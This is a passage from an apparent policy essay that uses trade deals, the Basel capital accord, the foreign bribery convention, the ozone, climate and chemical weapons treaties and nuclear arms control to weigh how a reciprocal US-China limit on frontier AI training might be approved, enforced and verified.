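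That arrangement lasted a long time but eventually ended. In the 1960s imports began to hurt the textile and steel industries. Their unions turned against freer trade, and many Democrats followed them. In 1998 House Democrats voted 171–29 against giving President Clinton, a fellow Democrat, new negotiating authority. *Trade Policy Transitions*, by Bowen, Broz and Rosendorff, dates the end of the era that began in 1932 to 2015, and describes the years since as a retreat from reciprocal liberalization.

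### Bank capital and the Basel Accord

A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before its depositors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers dislike holding it because it raises the cost of lending. In the early 1980s the largest American banks had far too little. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest had lent 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, and then all three countries became unable to service their debts.

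The rescue went through the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which wanted $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to pay but demanded that the banks hold more capital. The banks objected that they were already struggling to compete with foreign banks, especially Japanese ones, that operated under looser rules. Congress responded by linking higher requirements at home to an international agreement on capital.

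This is nearly the same competitiveness objection as in the AI debate, and Congress responded by seeking a matching duty on the rival. American banks remained regulated in the meantime. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) mentions capital ratios that the American authorities intended to keep alongside any new ones. The demand for a matching duty abroad therefore applied to a further tightening of the rules.

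The United States began with Britain. On January 8, 1987, after three months of talks, American regulators and the Bank of England proposed a common way of measuring capital and a common minimum for all banks in both countries. The Bank of England said that international banks had increasingly been asking for such convergence, and hoped that Japan and other leading financial countries would follow. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the pact a "breakthrough", Time reported. A British minister said in UK Parliament's *International Banking Supervision* that the two governments were discussing it with Japanese and European supervisors. By December, 12 industrial countries, including Japan, had a joint framework, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies will seek public comment on a proposed framework for risk-based capital* (1987). The final accord followed in July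 1988.

Its central rule was that an international bank must hold capital worth at least 8 percent of its loans, after weighting them for risk. A $100 loan to an ordinary company counted in full and required $8 of capital. A $100 mortgage counted for half and required $4. A $100 loan to a bank in a rich country counted for a fifth and required $1.60, and a loan to a rich country's government required nothing.

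Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who were angry at the banks without making the banks pay, so they proposed an agreement that would move income from Japanese banks to American ones. On this account, Japan wanted to keep things as they were, and accepted a rule aimed largely at its own banks only after the United States used its power in financial markets to make that impossible. New York and London were the two foreign cities where a large Japanese bank most needed to do business. Once their regulators had agreed on a standard, Tokyo could reasonably expect its banks to face it whether or not Japan helped write the final text.

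If the aim was to move income away from Japanese banks, the 1988 Basle Accord seems to have failed. Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63 percent, while the effect on shareholders elsewhere was not significant. Scott and Iwahara's *In Search of a Level Playing Field* (1995) found that the accord had done little to even out competition between American and Japanese banks, because the two countries still differed in accounting, taxes and the help that a failing bank could expect. The accord also let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on shares they owned as capital, a concession that suited Japan particularly well because its banks owned a great many shares.

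These findings contradict the American negotiators' hopes more than the argument of Oatley and Nabors, which is mainly about why governments wanted the accord and how they got it. They also suggest that a reciprocal commitment can settle a domestic dispute even if the two sides' obligations are not closely equivalent. Once American banks had the common rules they had asked for, it was hard for them to keep citing Japan as a reason to refuse capital requirements. With an AI agreement, legislators worried about national security would presumably look more closely at what China had given up.

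The accord had no international enforcement. The IMF (1996) thought this had helped the committee of supervisors in Basel that wrote it, as had the committee's careful consultation with banks and its small, unchanging membership. According to Quillin, more than 100 countries had adopted the standard by the late 1990s, although nobody made a systematic effort to spread it. Quillin adds that regulators wanted to be seen enforcing it and banks wanted to comply. A bank can advertise its capital ratio to lenders as a sign of health, but an AI company has less to gain from advertising that it trained a smaller model than it could have.

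Oatley thinks the accord may have made banks less safe. A loan to a heavily indebted start-up required as much capital as one to a top-rated corporation but earned more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up. They also learned to package their best loans as securities and move them off their books, which left the worse ones behind. Regulators wanted to repair the rules, but every change favoured some banks over others. German officials held up publication of the proposed revisions to protect advantages for German banks, and European governments objected to a method that American banks were better equipped to use. Oatley wrote that better domestic regulation was "being held hostage" until the international talks finished.

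The same could happen to a reciprocal limit on AI. A compute cap or a test that suits today's models may be useless in two years, and a government that has promised to move only in step with its rival will have to wait for that rival before fixing it. Oatley proposed an agreement on broad objectives, with each country free to write its own detailed rules and others reviewing the results. Such an agreement is easier to update but harder to present as an equal burden.

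American banks' support for common standards has depended on the alternative. In 2023 American regulators proposed a version of the latest Basel rules that was much stricter than the international text. It failed because Congress, the industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). In March 2026 the regulators proposed a replacement that would reduce the core capital of the largest banks by up to an estimated 4.8 percent, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). The call for a level playing field had helped to raise the American standard in the 1980s, but forty years later the gap between the American proposal and the Basel text gave opponents a reason to keep the standard down.

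### The ban on foreign bribery

The United States went first on bribery. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, whether or not other countries did the same. Congress passed it after investigators found that hundreds of companies were making questionable payments abroad.

For the next twenty years American companies complained that they were losing contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. Companies in Germany and France could even deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. Politicians did not want to defend bribery, so instead of repealing the law, Congress asked the president in 1988 to seek an agreement with other industrial countries. They signed one in 1997 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies. It required each party to make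 foreign bribery a crime under its own law.

American companies gained from this convention without giving up much, because their own law already bound them. European and Japanese exporters lost a way of winning contracts. The parties review one another's laws and prosecutions, but the convention has no penalty for a government that passes a law and then rarely applies it, and enforcement has been very uneven. In 2006, for example, Britain stopped an investigation into payments by the arms company BAE Systems in connection with Saudi contracts, citing national security. American prosecutors partly offset this unevenness by pursuing foreign companies that came within reach of American law. One of them, the German company Siemens, agreed in 2008 to pay $800 million to the American authorities.

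China never joined the convention, so its companies, an important group of competitors, were not bound by it. But the companies had originally complained about Europe and Japan, and most of those countries had now accepted the same duty. If that had been the companies' only objection, it should have faded.

The argument that the foreign bribery law hurts American competitiveness came back in February 2025. According to the ABA Journal's *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*, President Trump told the attorney general to stop opening new cases for 180 days and to write guidelines that give weight to "American economic competitiveness with respect to other nations". The text of the order, the White House's *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), accuses earlier officials of stretching the law beyond its proper bounds. A fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Restores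 American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025), goes further and says national security depends on American companies gaining "strategic commercial advantages around the world". Reciprocal commitments cannot meet that goal, because they would put American companies on equal terms with their competitors rather than ahead of them.

Axios' *Who benefits from the White House pause on fighting corruption* (2025) pointed out that the pause may put law-abiding companies at a disadvantage when they compete for government contracts against companies willing to bribe. An American company that does not intend to pay bribes is better off if its American rivals cannot pay them either.

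The Justice Department in effect ended the pause when it issued its new guidelines on June 9, 2025, according to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Enforcement has not returned to its old level. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counted seven Justice Department actions in 2025, only two of them against companies, and one case that the department dropped after the company gave up its profits. The law firm had recorded no lower total since it began counting in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the law in civil cases, brought no actions in 2025 and had brought none in 2026 by the time of Mondaq's summer edition.

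*The State Of FCPA Enforcement* (Thad McBride, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's list of corporate enforcement actions, last updated in July, showed only one for 2026. Scoular, an agricultural company, had used customs brokers to pay more than $400,000 in bribes to Mexican officials and agreed to a penalty of over $10 million. Some of the money had reached people linked to drug cartels. Prosecutors now prioritize cases involving cartels and bribery that harms identifiable American companies. They now also treat the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which Congress wrote to restrain American business, as a way to protect it.

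The law is still in force, and prosecutors continue to charge individuals. On October 30, 2026, a former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance company BizJet pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

Other countries have not followed the American retreat. The European Union adopted a new anti-corruption directive, and Britain's Serious Fraud Office concluded its first settlement of this kind with a company in several years, as the summer edition reported. Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running bribery investigations in the autumn. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees a European commitment to the norms even without the United States. It is early to judge, since large bribery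 cases take years, but so far the convention looks more like a set of national laws, each with its own domestic supporters, than a bargain that collapses when one party stops enforcing it. A compute cap would probably be more fragile, because a country that kept its cap after its rival had dropped one would fall further behind every month.

### What an AI developer would gain

AI developers would not be offered quite what companies were offered in any of the three cases. The 1934 act could give a tractor maker new customers in France without the company giving anything up. A mutual limit on AI would bring an American developer no new customers. The developer would have to test, wait or train smaller models, in exchange for knowing that its Chinese competitors had to do the same. It would benefit only if it loses more from its competitors being unrestricted than it gains from being unrestricted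 itself.

Trade reciprocity also set one industry against another. Tractor makers, for example, lobbied for deals whose costs fell on shoe factories. Under a mutual AI limit, the same companies would bear the costs and get the relief, so the deal would not automatically create a separate group of winners with money and lobbyists. It could do so only if it included an added benefit, such as permission to sell more American chips in China.

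American banks and exporters are the closer comparison, since they too gained mostly relief. They wanted their rivals bound because they were already bound or expected to be. Exporters had been subject to the bribery law for twenty years before the convention, and Congress was determined to make banks hold more capital. Without common rules, both would have faced rules that applied only to Americans. A frontier developer in the United States currently faces no waiting period unless a mutual one is agreed, so if it expects this to continue, it has little reason to lobby for a treaty. If Congress were close to imposing the wait on American companies alone, the same developer would have a strong reason to ask that China be bound as well.

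## Ozone, climate and chemical weapons: penalties for outsiders and demands that others join

American chemical companies were in roughly that position in the 1980s. The US government had already restricted part of their business and could restrict more without a foreign agreement, and in 1986 the companies endorsed international limits. The Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, followed in 1987. In April 1997 the chemical industry helped to get the Chemical Weapons Convention through the US Senate. Three months later the Senate voted 95–0 for conditions that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change could not meet. In all three debates Americans demanded that other countries accept limits too, which helped the first two treaties but kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol.

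### How chemical makers came to support the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and above all spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the sunlight that causes skin cancer. The law professor Cass Sunstein recounts how the industry fought back in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). An executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative".

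Consumers believed the chemists and cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate any substance likely to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. A year later the agency banned CFCs in most spray cans, and American production of cans containing them fell by nearly 95 percent. European governments thought the science too weak to justify the cost. Britain earned a good deal from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the biggest producers. Europe soon overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions.

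In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed a European ban on CFC spray cans, which the United States had already banned. The proposal would have put American companies on equal terms with their European competitors, but industry organizations objected vigorously, partly because they feared that more controls on CFCs would follow. They preferred an unequal rule on spray cans to a worldwide campaign against their product.

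Their position changed in 1986, apparently because they had made progress on safe substitutes. DuPont now supported an international freeze on emissions. Sunstein thinks their motives remain unclear but finds several likely. CFCs were not especially profitable and brought bad publicity, and American companies expected to be better than foreign ones at making the replacements. A more expensive substitute sells only where the law restricts the original, so a worldwide limit on CFCs would create a worldwide market for the replacements. DuPont also warned that if too few countries joined, production would move to those that stayed out. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed the substitutes in secret.

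American law gave the companies another reason to support a treaty. The EPA still had its power from 1977, and in 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on these chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half and eventually their near-elimination. The industry still argued only for a freeze, so the treaty went further than its new supporters had asked.

The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal to cut it by 95 percent and a European one to freeze it. Developing countries could increase their use up to a set level for ten years, and then had another ten years to halve it. A fund that began with $400 million helped them pay. The Senate approved the protocol unanimously.

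Sunstein reproduces, from a book by the economist Scott Barrett, the EPA's estimates of what the United States would gain. Monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Countries join the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
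| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, American cuts were worth about 65 times their cost even if no other country made any. Sunstein concludes that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. But the bottom row shows that acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage, because other countries would have caused nearly all of it by 2100 anyway. Foreign cuts more than doubled the policy's value.

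Sunstein attributes the American enthusiasm largely to calculations like this one. They mattered inside the administration, where the budget office resisted strict controls until the president's economic advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. But they don't fully explain the enthusiasm. The spray-can ban came nine years earlier, when the science was much less certain, and Sunstein grants that the EPA may have had an interest in favourable numbers. The low cost estimate is probably the more telling part of the calculation, since it fits with how little the companies resisted.

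### The ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that did not join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, after a few years, to stop selling to them. They later extended the import ban to goods that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. An outsider could avoid the penalty by showing that it observed the treaty's limits.

A country that stayed outside would thus lose its customers in every member state if it made CFCs, or its suppliers if it made none. Each new member shrank the market outside and made staying there more expensive. The threat was also credible, because members gained from carrying it out. The import ban protected their companies from cheap foreign CFCs and made it pointless to move a factory abroad, which was what DuPont had worried about. A legislator with the same worry only had to expect members to protect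 their own markets, rather than trust a promise from every possible competitor.

Worldwide emissions of these chemicals have since fallen by more than 95 percent, according to Sunstein. But the penalty did not stop a member from cheating in secret. In 2019 scientists used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of an unexpected rise in one banned CFC to eastern China. Such measurements would not reveal a secret AI training run.

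The treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members. In *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, Shepherd (2014) proposed that negotiators consider such a clause for the next climate agreement, as a way to broaden American participation. Barrett is more cautious, arguing in an article on the successor to Kyoto that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a whole climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. Nearly everything a country exports takes energy to make, so members would have to block much of their own trade. He recommends separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it.

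### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The United States was among the countries that threatened outsiders with penalties at Montreal, but in the chemical weapons case a penalty would have hurt American companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also requires members to declare factories that handle certain industrial chemicals and to let inspectors in. The United States signed it in January 1993. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the army's ageing stockpile in 1985, so giving up the weapons was a small sacrifice. Senators argued about inspections, cost and whether other countries would comply.

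Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with outsiders. Three years after the convention took effect, the ban extended to a second group of chemicals, many of which have ordinary commercial uses. The convention was going to take effect on April 29, 1997, whether or not the United States had joined.

American chemical companies therefore wanted to join. In the April 23 debate (Congressional Record, 1997), Senator John Kerry cited a warning from 53 chief executives that staying out could jeopardize the industry's status as the world's preferred supplier. Many in the industry expected to lose about $600 million a year, or 1 percent of their $60 billion in exports, if the United States stayed out. Of the roughly 2,000 facilities that joining would affect, about 1,800 would fill in a short form and the other 200 would probably be inspected. The expected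 loss was not ruinous, but it was larger than the burden of joining, and the companies facing it knew how to lobby.

Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma, one of the opponents who spoke that day, said that nobody in the Senate had claimed the treaty was verifiable, and that Iraq was making chemical weapons even though United Nations inspectors there had wider powers than the treaty would provide. He said that Russia had broken five earlier arms treaties, and that the countries he feared most, such as Libya and North Korea, were not going to join. He also doubted that small chemical firms could cope with rules that suited the 192 large firms in the main trade association.

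The Senate considered a condition that would have made the United States wait to join the convention until Russia ratified it. This was a reciprocal commitment in its strictest form, and the Senate did not insist on it. Supporters relied instead on 28 other conditions that both parties had agreed to, including a search warrant requirement when a facility refuses inspectors and a $25 million annual limit on the American contribution. These were enough for Bob Dole, who had said as the Republican candidate for president in 1996 that he wanted effective verification, real reductions "down to zero" and a truly global treaty. Inhofe replied that the convention met none of these three requirements.

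The Senate approved the treaty the next day by 74 to 26, seven votes more than it needed. All 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans voted in favour, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). China ratified within days and Russia that November, though Inhofe had doubted very seriously that either would. His warnings about compliance have held up better. He told the Senate that Russia had developed a chemical weapon from ingredients the treaty did not list. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent from a family that the treaty still did not list. An AI agreement that defined dangerous models by the compute used to train them could have the same weakness if developers found another way to make such models.

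### The condition that Kyoto could not meet

In 1992 the Senate approved a framework treaty on climate change that contained no numerical limits on emissions. The treaty's members, including the United States, agreed in Berlin in 1995 to negotiate binding limits for developed countries only. Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, responded with a resolution in July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference. It stated that the United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and should not accept limits unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same period. The resolution was not binding, but it had 65 sponsors and no senator voted against it.

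The debate in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows that the sponsors had quite different reasons. Byrd believed that the climate was changing and that governments should act at once. He wanted every large emitter to accept binding commitments, though China's could be modest at first and need not equal America's. Hagel called the need for any treaty "questionable". He said that scientists had not established a problem, and asked whether some international police force would shut down American companies. Wendell Ford, a Democrat from Kentucky, talked about coal miners and factories in his state. A binding Chinese target would have met Byrd's main condition, but it would not have addressed Hagel's scientific doubts and would have done little for Ford's miners.

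The competitiveness objection had some basis. A draft study of six industries for the Department of Energy, including steel, cement and chemicals, found that limits on participating countries alone would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to nonparticipating countries. Hagel expected China to be the largest emitter by 2015.

The Kyoto Protocol set the United States a target for 2008 to 2012 of 7 percent below its 1990 emissions. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, although its emissions had already fallen 30 percent below that. Germany accepted an 8 percent cut, but the collapse of East German industry had already reduced its emissions by 10 percent. China and India accepted no targets, and the protocol had no trade penalty for countries that stayed outside. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001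 because it exempted "80% of the world" and would hurt the economy.

The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose estimates Sunstein uses, put the Kyoto Protocol's most likely cost to the United States at $325 billion. That is about fifteen times the estimate for the Montreal Protocol, without adjusting for inflation. According to some of the most influential analyses of the time, the United States would have lost on balance even if every party had complied. Chinese participation would have made the agreement cheaper as well as fairer. If companies could have bought emission permits from anywhere in the world, the cost would have fallen to $91 billion, because cutting emissions is often cheaper in poorer countries. The Senate's demand therefore had an economic basis, though senators hardly mentioned it.

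Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, thinks Sunstein makes ozone depletion and climate change look too similar. He points out that far more activities cause climate change, and that dealing with it takes a much wider range of measures. If he is right, a better-designed Kyoto would still have been much harder to pass than Montreal.

The Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol without a single vote against, although it too let developing countries wait. That casts some doubt on the senators' sincerity in 1997, when they demanded that developing countries make commitments "within the same compliance period". Sunstein thinks developing countries were very unlikely to agree, and he reads the resolution as meaning, in effect, that the United States should accept no commitments at all. The senators could have answered that Montreal, unlike Kyoto, set a date for developing countries to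 start making cuts.

### What the opponents did when China made a promise

In November 2014 Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended to have its emissions peak around 2030 and to get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. China had already made a voluntary pledge under the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, but this time its target was paired with an American one, so senators who had objected to China's exemption could judge a specific exchange.

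Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who was about to become majority leader, said the deal required China "to do nothing at all for 16 years". Jacobson (2014), in a fact-check for PolitiFact, rated this mostly false because that much wind, solar and nuclear power would take years to build, so China would have to start long before 2030. But Jacobson granted that the pledges were not binding and that China may already have been planning to do what it promised. Senator John Thune's office similarly complained in *Thune Statement on President’s Carbon Emissions Agreement With China* (2014) that there was little reason to expect China to comply.

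In January 2015 Senator Roy Blunt of Missouri proposed an amendment calling the announcement a bad deal and opposing any agreement with "disparate" commitments for the United States and other countries. The vote was 51 to 46 in favor, short of the 60 votes needed to pass, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *International Climate Action* (2015). Blunt's main argument, quoted in Friedman's *Close vote in Senate previews GOP attacks on Obama’s global climate strategy* (2015), was that the Chinese had agreed to increase their emissions. The majority voted against unequal commitments, although Byrd had told the Senate in 1997 that commitments need not be identical.

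These reactions do not prove bad faith, since a senator who sincerely wanted a binding commitment from China could have voted with Blunt. McConnell and Inhofe had both co-sponsored the 1997 resolution. Byrd had warned at the time that "mere promises" would not be enough, and China's 2014 pledge was only a promise.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a better test, because it covered all countries. Each country sets its own target and must report on its progress, but may miss the target without breaking the agreement. Susan Biniaz, for many years the State Department's lead climate lawyer, helped negotiate the agreement, so she is not a neutral source. Biniaz (2019), in *The Paris Agreement*, says that it met the requirements of the Byrd-Hagel resolution in spirit, though the resolution did not strictly apply to non-binding targets. Hagel also told a House hearing in 2019 that he had supported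 Paris because it met his resolution's requirements.

Other sponsors did not follow him. In May 2017 Inhofe and McConnell led 22 Republican senators in urging President Trump to withdraw. Their letter described Paris as an obstacle to undoing the Clean Power Plan, Obama's limits on emissions from power stations, because they feared that environmentalists would use the agreement in court (Burger 2017, *Republican Senators’ New Legal Arguments for Withdrawal from Paris Agreement Wrong*). *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* (Biniaz) finds that the resolution played no apparent part in how the Trump administration and the Senate judged Paris. Trump did complain, when announcing the withdrawal, that China could go on increasing its emissions for years. But the senators' letter was chiefly about a domestic rule they wanted to undo, and no Chinese promise could have made that rule more attractive to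 them.

In January 2026 the United States moved to leave the 1992 framework treaty as well, according to *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026). That treaty sets no numerical limit on American emissions, so it is hard to see how it gave China an advantage.

The demand was probably a sincere condition for Byrd, and it became one for Hagel, whose doubts in 1997 had gone much further. For Inhofe it looks like one reason among several. In 1997 he objected that the chemical weapons treaty was not global and said Russia should ratify it first. But he had also been one of the very few senators to vote against START II, a nuclear treaty that bound both Russia and the United States. His record, and the coal-state politics of McConnell and Ford, fit Aklin and Mildenberger's view that climate policy is a fight over domestic costs. China never offered binding limits, so no one knows how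 many of the 95 senators would have voted for a treaty that included them.

Paris also shows how meeting such a demand can weaken an agreement. The Obama administration wanted rich and poor countries treated equally and could not expect the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty. Milkoreit's *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* uses Putnam's two-level game to show how these domestic constraints shaped the agreement's terms. Countries accepted the same kind of duty partly because it was so light. The light duty also let Obama join without the Senate, which made the agreement easy to leave. Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again, as Lawfare recounts.

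### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

| | CFCs | Chemical weapons | Greenhouse gases in 1997 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitute | In sight by 1986 | Hardly needed, since companies did not depend on the weapons | No | Not under a compute cap; testing needs none |
| Few producers | Yes | Few large stockpiles, but thousands of chemical plants | No | Yes, for now |
| United States ready to act alone | Yes, from 1978 | Yes, it was destroying its old stockpile | No | Only through voluntary review |
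| Penalty for outsiders | Trade ban | Trade limits | None | None yet; chips are the candidate |

Frontier AI resembles CFCs most in its small number of producers, so negotiators would face a much narrower range of activities than Magraw describes for climate. But DuPont could hope to sell its CFC customers a substitute, while a developer under a compute cap can offer its customers only a less capable model. Requiring tests before release is easier in this respect, because the developer can still sell a model that passes.

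The United States largely lacks a credible threat to act alone on frontier AI, where the executive order of June 2026 left reviews voluntary. With CFCs, by contrast, the EPA had the power to regulate domestically for ten years before the ozone treaty existed. The European Union could put some pressure on foreign developers that want to sell there, much as the chemical weapons treaty did on American exporters.

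The obvious penalty would be for parties to an agreement to refuse to sell advanced AI chips to any country whose developers escaped the common limits. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of these chips, and few companies can make them. If the United States and China both joined, the penalty could work well against a third country that offered itself as a refuge for unrestricted training.

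A ban on chip exports would be a much weaker threat between the two main rivals. Washington already restricts chip exports to China, so it has less left to threaten. Chips also keep working for years after delivery, so a ban would do less harm to a country that bought plenty before leaving. And the ban on CFC imports protected the members' own companies, while a ban on chip exports would reduce their chip makers' sales. Those companies would have a reason to lobby against the penalty, and a rival that expected them to succeed would not fear it much.

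## Arms control: approval, checking and exit

A threat to withhold chips would therefore do little to hold Washington and Beijing to an AI agreement. Washington and Moscow had even less trade to threaten each other with during the Cold War, but from 1972 they signed a series of agreements that limited their nuclear arsenals. A compute cap would be more like those agreements than like a ban on CFCs, because each country would give up some of its strength and depend on its rival to do the same. New START, the last of the nuclear agreements still in force, expired on February 5, 2026.

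### Three ways to approve a deal

A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which the AI agreement in the made-up legislature narrowly missed. A president without those votes can either ask both chambers for ordinary majorities or sign on his own authority. Richard Nixon did the first in 1972 with an agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which limited new long-range missiles for five years. It passed the Senate 88–2 and the House 329–7. Obama did the second with the Paris Agreement, but a successor can leave such an agreement just as easily.

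A president's signature might be enough for governments to exchange test results. It would probably not be enough for a compute cap or a waiting period, because private companies would have to comply, and the executive order of June 2026 gave no agency the power to compel them. Congress would have to pass a statute, whatever form the international commitment took.

### Why doves pay more for approval

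Some presidents find approval much harder to get than others, even for similar treaties. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) trace this to what senators can infer from a president's signature. They define hawks as more willing than doves to make sacrifices at home to gain an advantage over foreign adversaries. The president knows more than most senators about whether the rival will keep its word. A hawk would give up weapons only if he expected the rival to comply, so his signature reassures senators. They learn much less from a dove's signature, because he might want to cut weapons even if the rival cheated.

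A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will cheat on a deal. Like the worried legislator in the earlier example, she votes yes only if that chance is below 43 percent. A dovish president would propose the deal whether or not the rival was going to comply, so his proposal leaves her estimate at 50 percent and she votes no. A hawkish president would always propose it if the rival was going to comply, but only one time in five if the rival was going to cheat. His proposal lowers her estimate to about 17 percent, so she votes yes on the same deal.

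A dove can get around this with an endorsement from a tough-minded senator who specializes in defence and has the same information as the president. Such senators want something in return, and Kreps and colleagues call this extra concession the ratification premium. It is usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover, because an endorsement traded for an unrelated favour would do little to show that the treaty is safe. The endorsement can be convincing even when everyone knows what the president gave for it, since the senator would have demanded more to support an unsafe treaty.

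New START is their main example of a successful purchase. In 2002 George W. Bush signed a similar treaty with Russia, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT). The Senate approved it unanimously, although Senator John Kerry thought it extremely flimsy. Obama signed New START in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, compared with 1,700 to 2,200 under SORT, but it counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it carried. By some counts SORT's cuts were deeper.

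Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for the treaty. When he sent it to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernize the American nuclear force. His officials had at least 30 exchanges with Jon Kyl of Arizona, to whom other Republicans had more or less delegated the negotiations. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, Obama raised the offer to $85 billion over ten years. Kyl still refused, but Obama kept the money in the package and won over another conservative, Bob Corker of Tennessee. The treaty passed in December by 71–26, with about a third of the Republicans in favour.

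| Agreement | President who signed it | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Withdrawn without a vote |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | Rejected, 48–51 |
| SORT, 2002 | Bush, Republican | Unanimous approval |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 |

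Carter came closer to success with SALT II than the table suggests. Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia whose lead other senators followed on defence, said he would support the treaty if the military budget grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 percent. He resisted through the summer and autumn, then announced an increase of about 4 percent on December 12, 1979. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and more military spending could no longer persuade enough senators that the treaty was safe. The political scientist Dan Caldwell believes the Senate would have approved it in August, so Carter may have lost the treaty by haggling over the budget for months.

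The comparison cannot separate distrust of doves from ordinary partisanship. Many Republicans wanted to deny Obama a victory, and in Kreps and colleagues' model that motive has the same effect as hawkishness. Relations had also worsened between the two treaties, notably when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008.

On AI, a dove would be a president who would like American developers to slow down whatever China does. To win approval for a limit, such a president might have to offer more money for military AI or exempt some government data centres. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra defence spending that Carter and Obama promised, but Beijing might well object to extra data centres, because the same chips can train a frontier model. The president might also have to make concessions to more groups. Few interest groups lobby on arms control, whereas AI companies have a great deal at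 stake and often know more about their models than the president does.

A president who talks about beating China could probably get an AI agreement approved more easily, but he might be slower to accept one. According to the model in *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), hawks can renegotiate more effectively after an election because people believe their threats to walk away. This can lead them to reject deals that would benefit both sides.

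In China, a dove may be better placed than a hawk to make a deal. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that a hawkish reputation helps where voters can punish a leader for trusting an enemy. An autocrat does not need to reassure voters, and the insiders who could remove him usually know the facts already, so his desire for a deal matters more than a hawkish reputation. Goldfien's cases are Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Each paired an elected hawk with an autocratic dove, so the cases show that this combination can work, but not how often others fail.

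### A law that waits for the rival

Congress could also act before any agreement by passing a statute with a trigger clause. The statute might require a 60-day waiting period, but the rule would take effect only when a named official certified that China had an equivalent one. A legislator worried about China could vote for this immediately, since American companies would have to wait only if Chinese companies did too. The bill would need only ordinary majorities. Beijing would know how the United States would respond if China passed its own law, and would not have to guess whether a president could get a treaty through the Senate.

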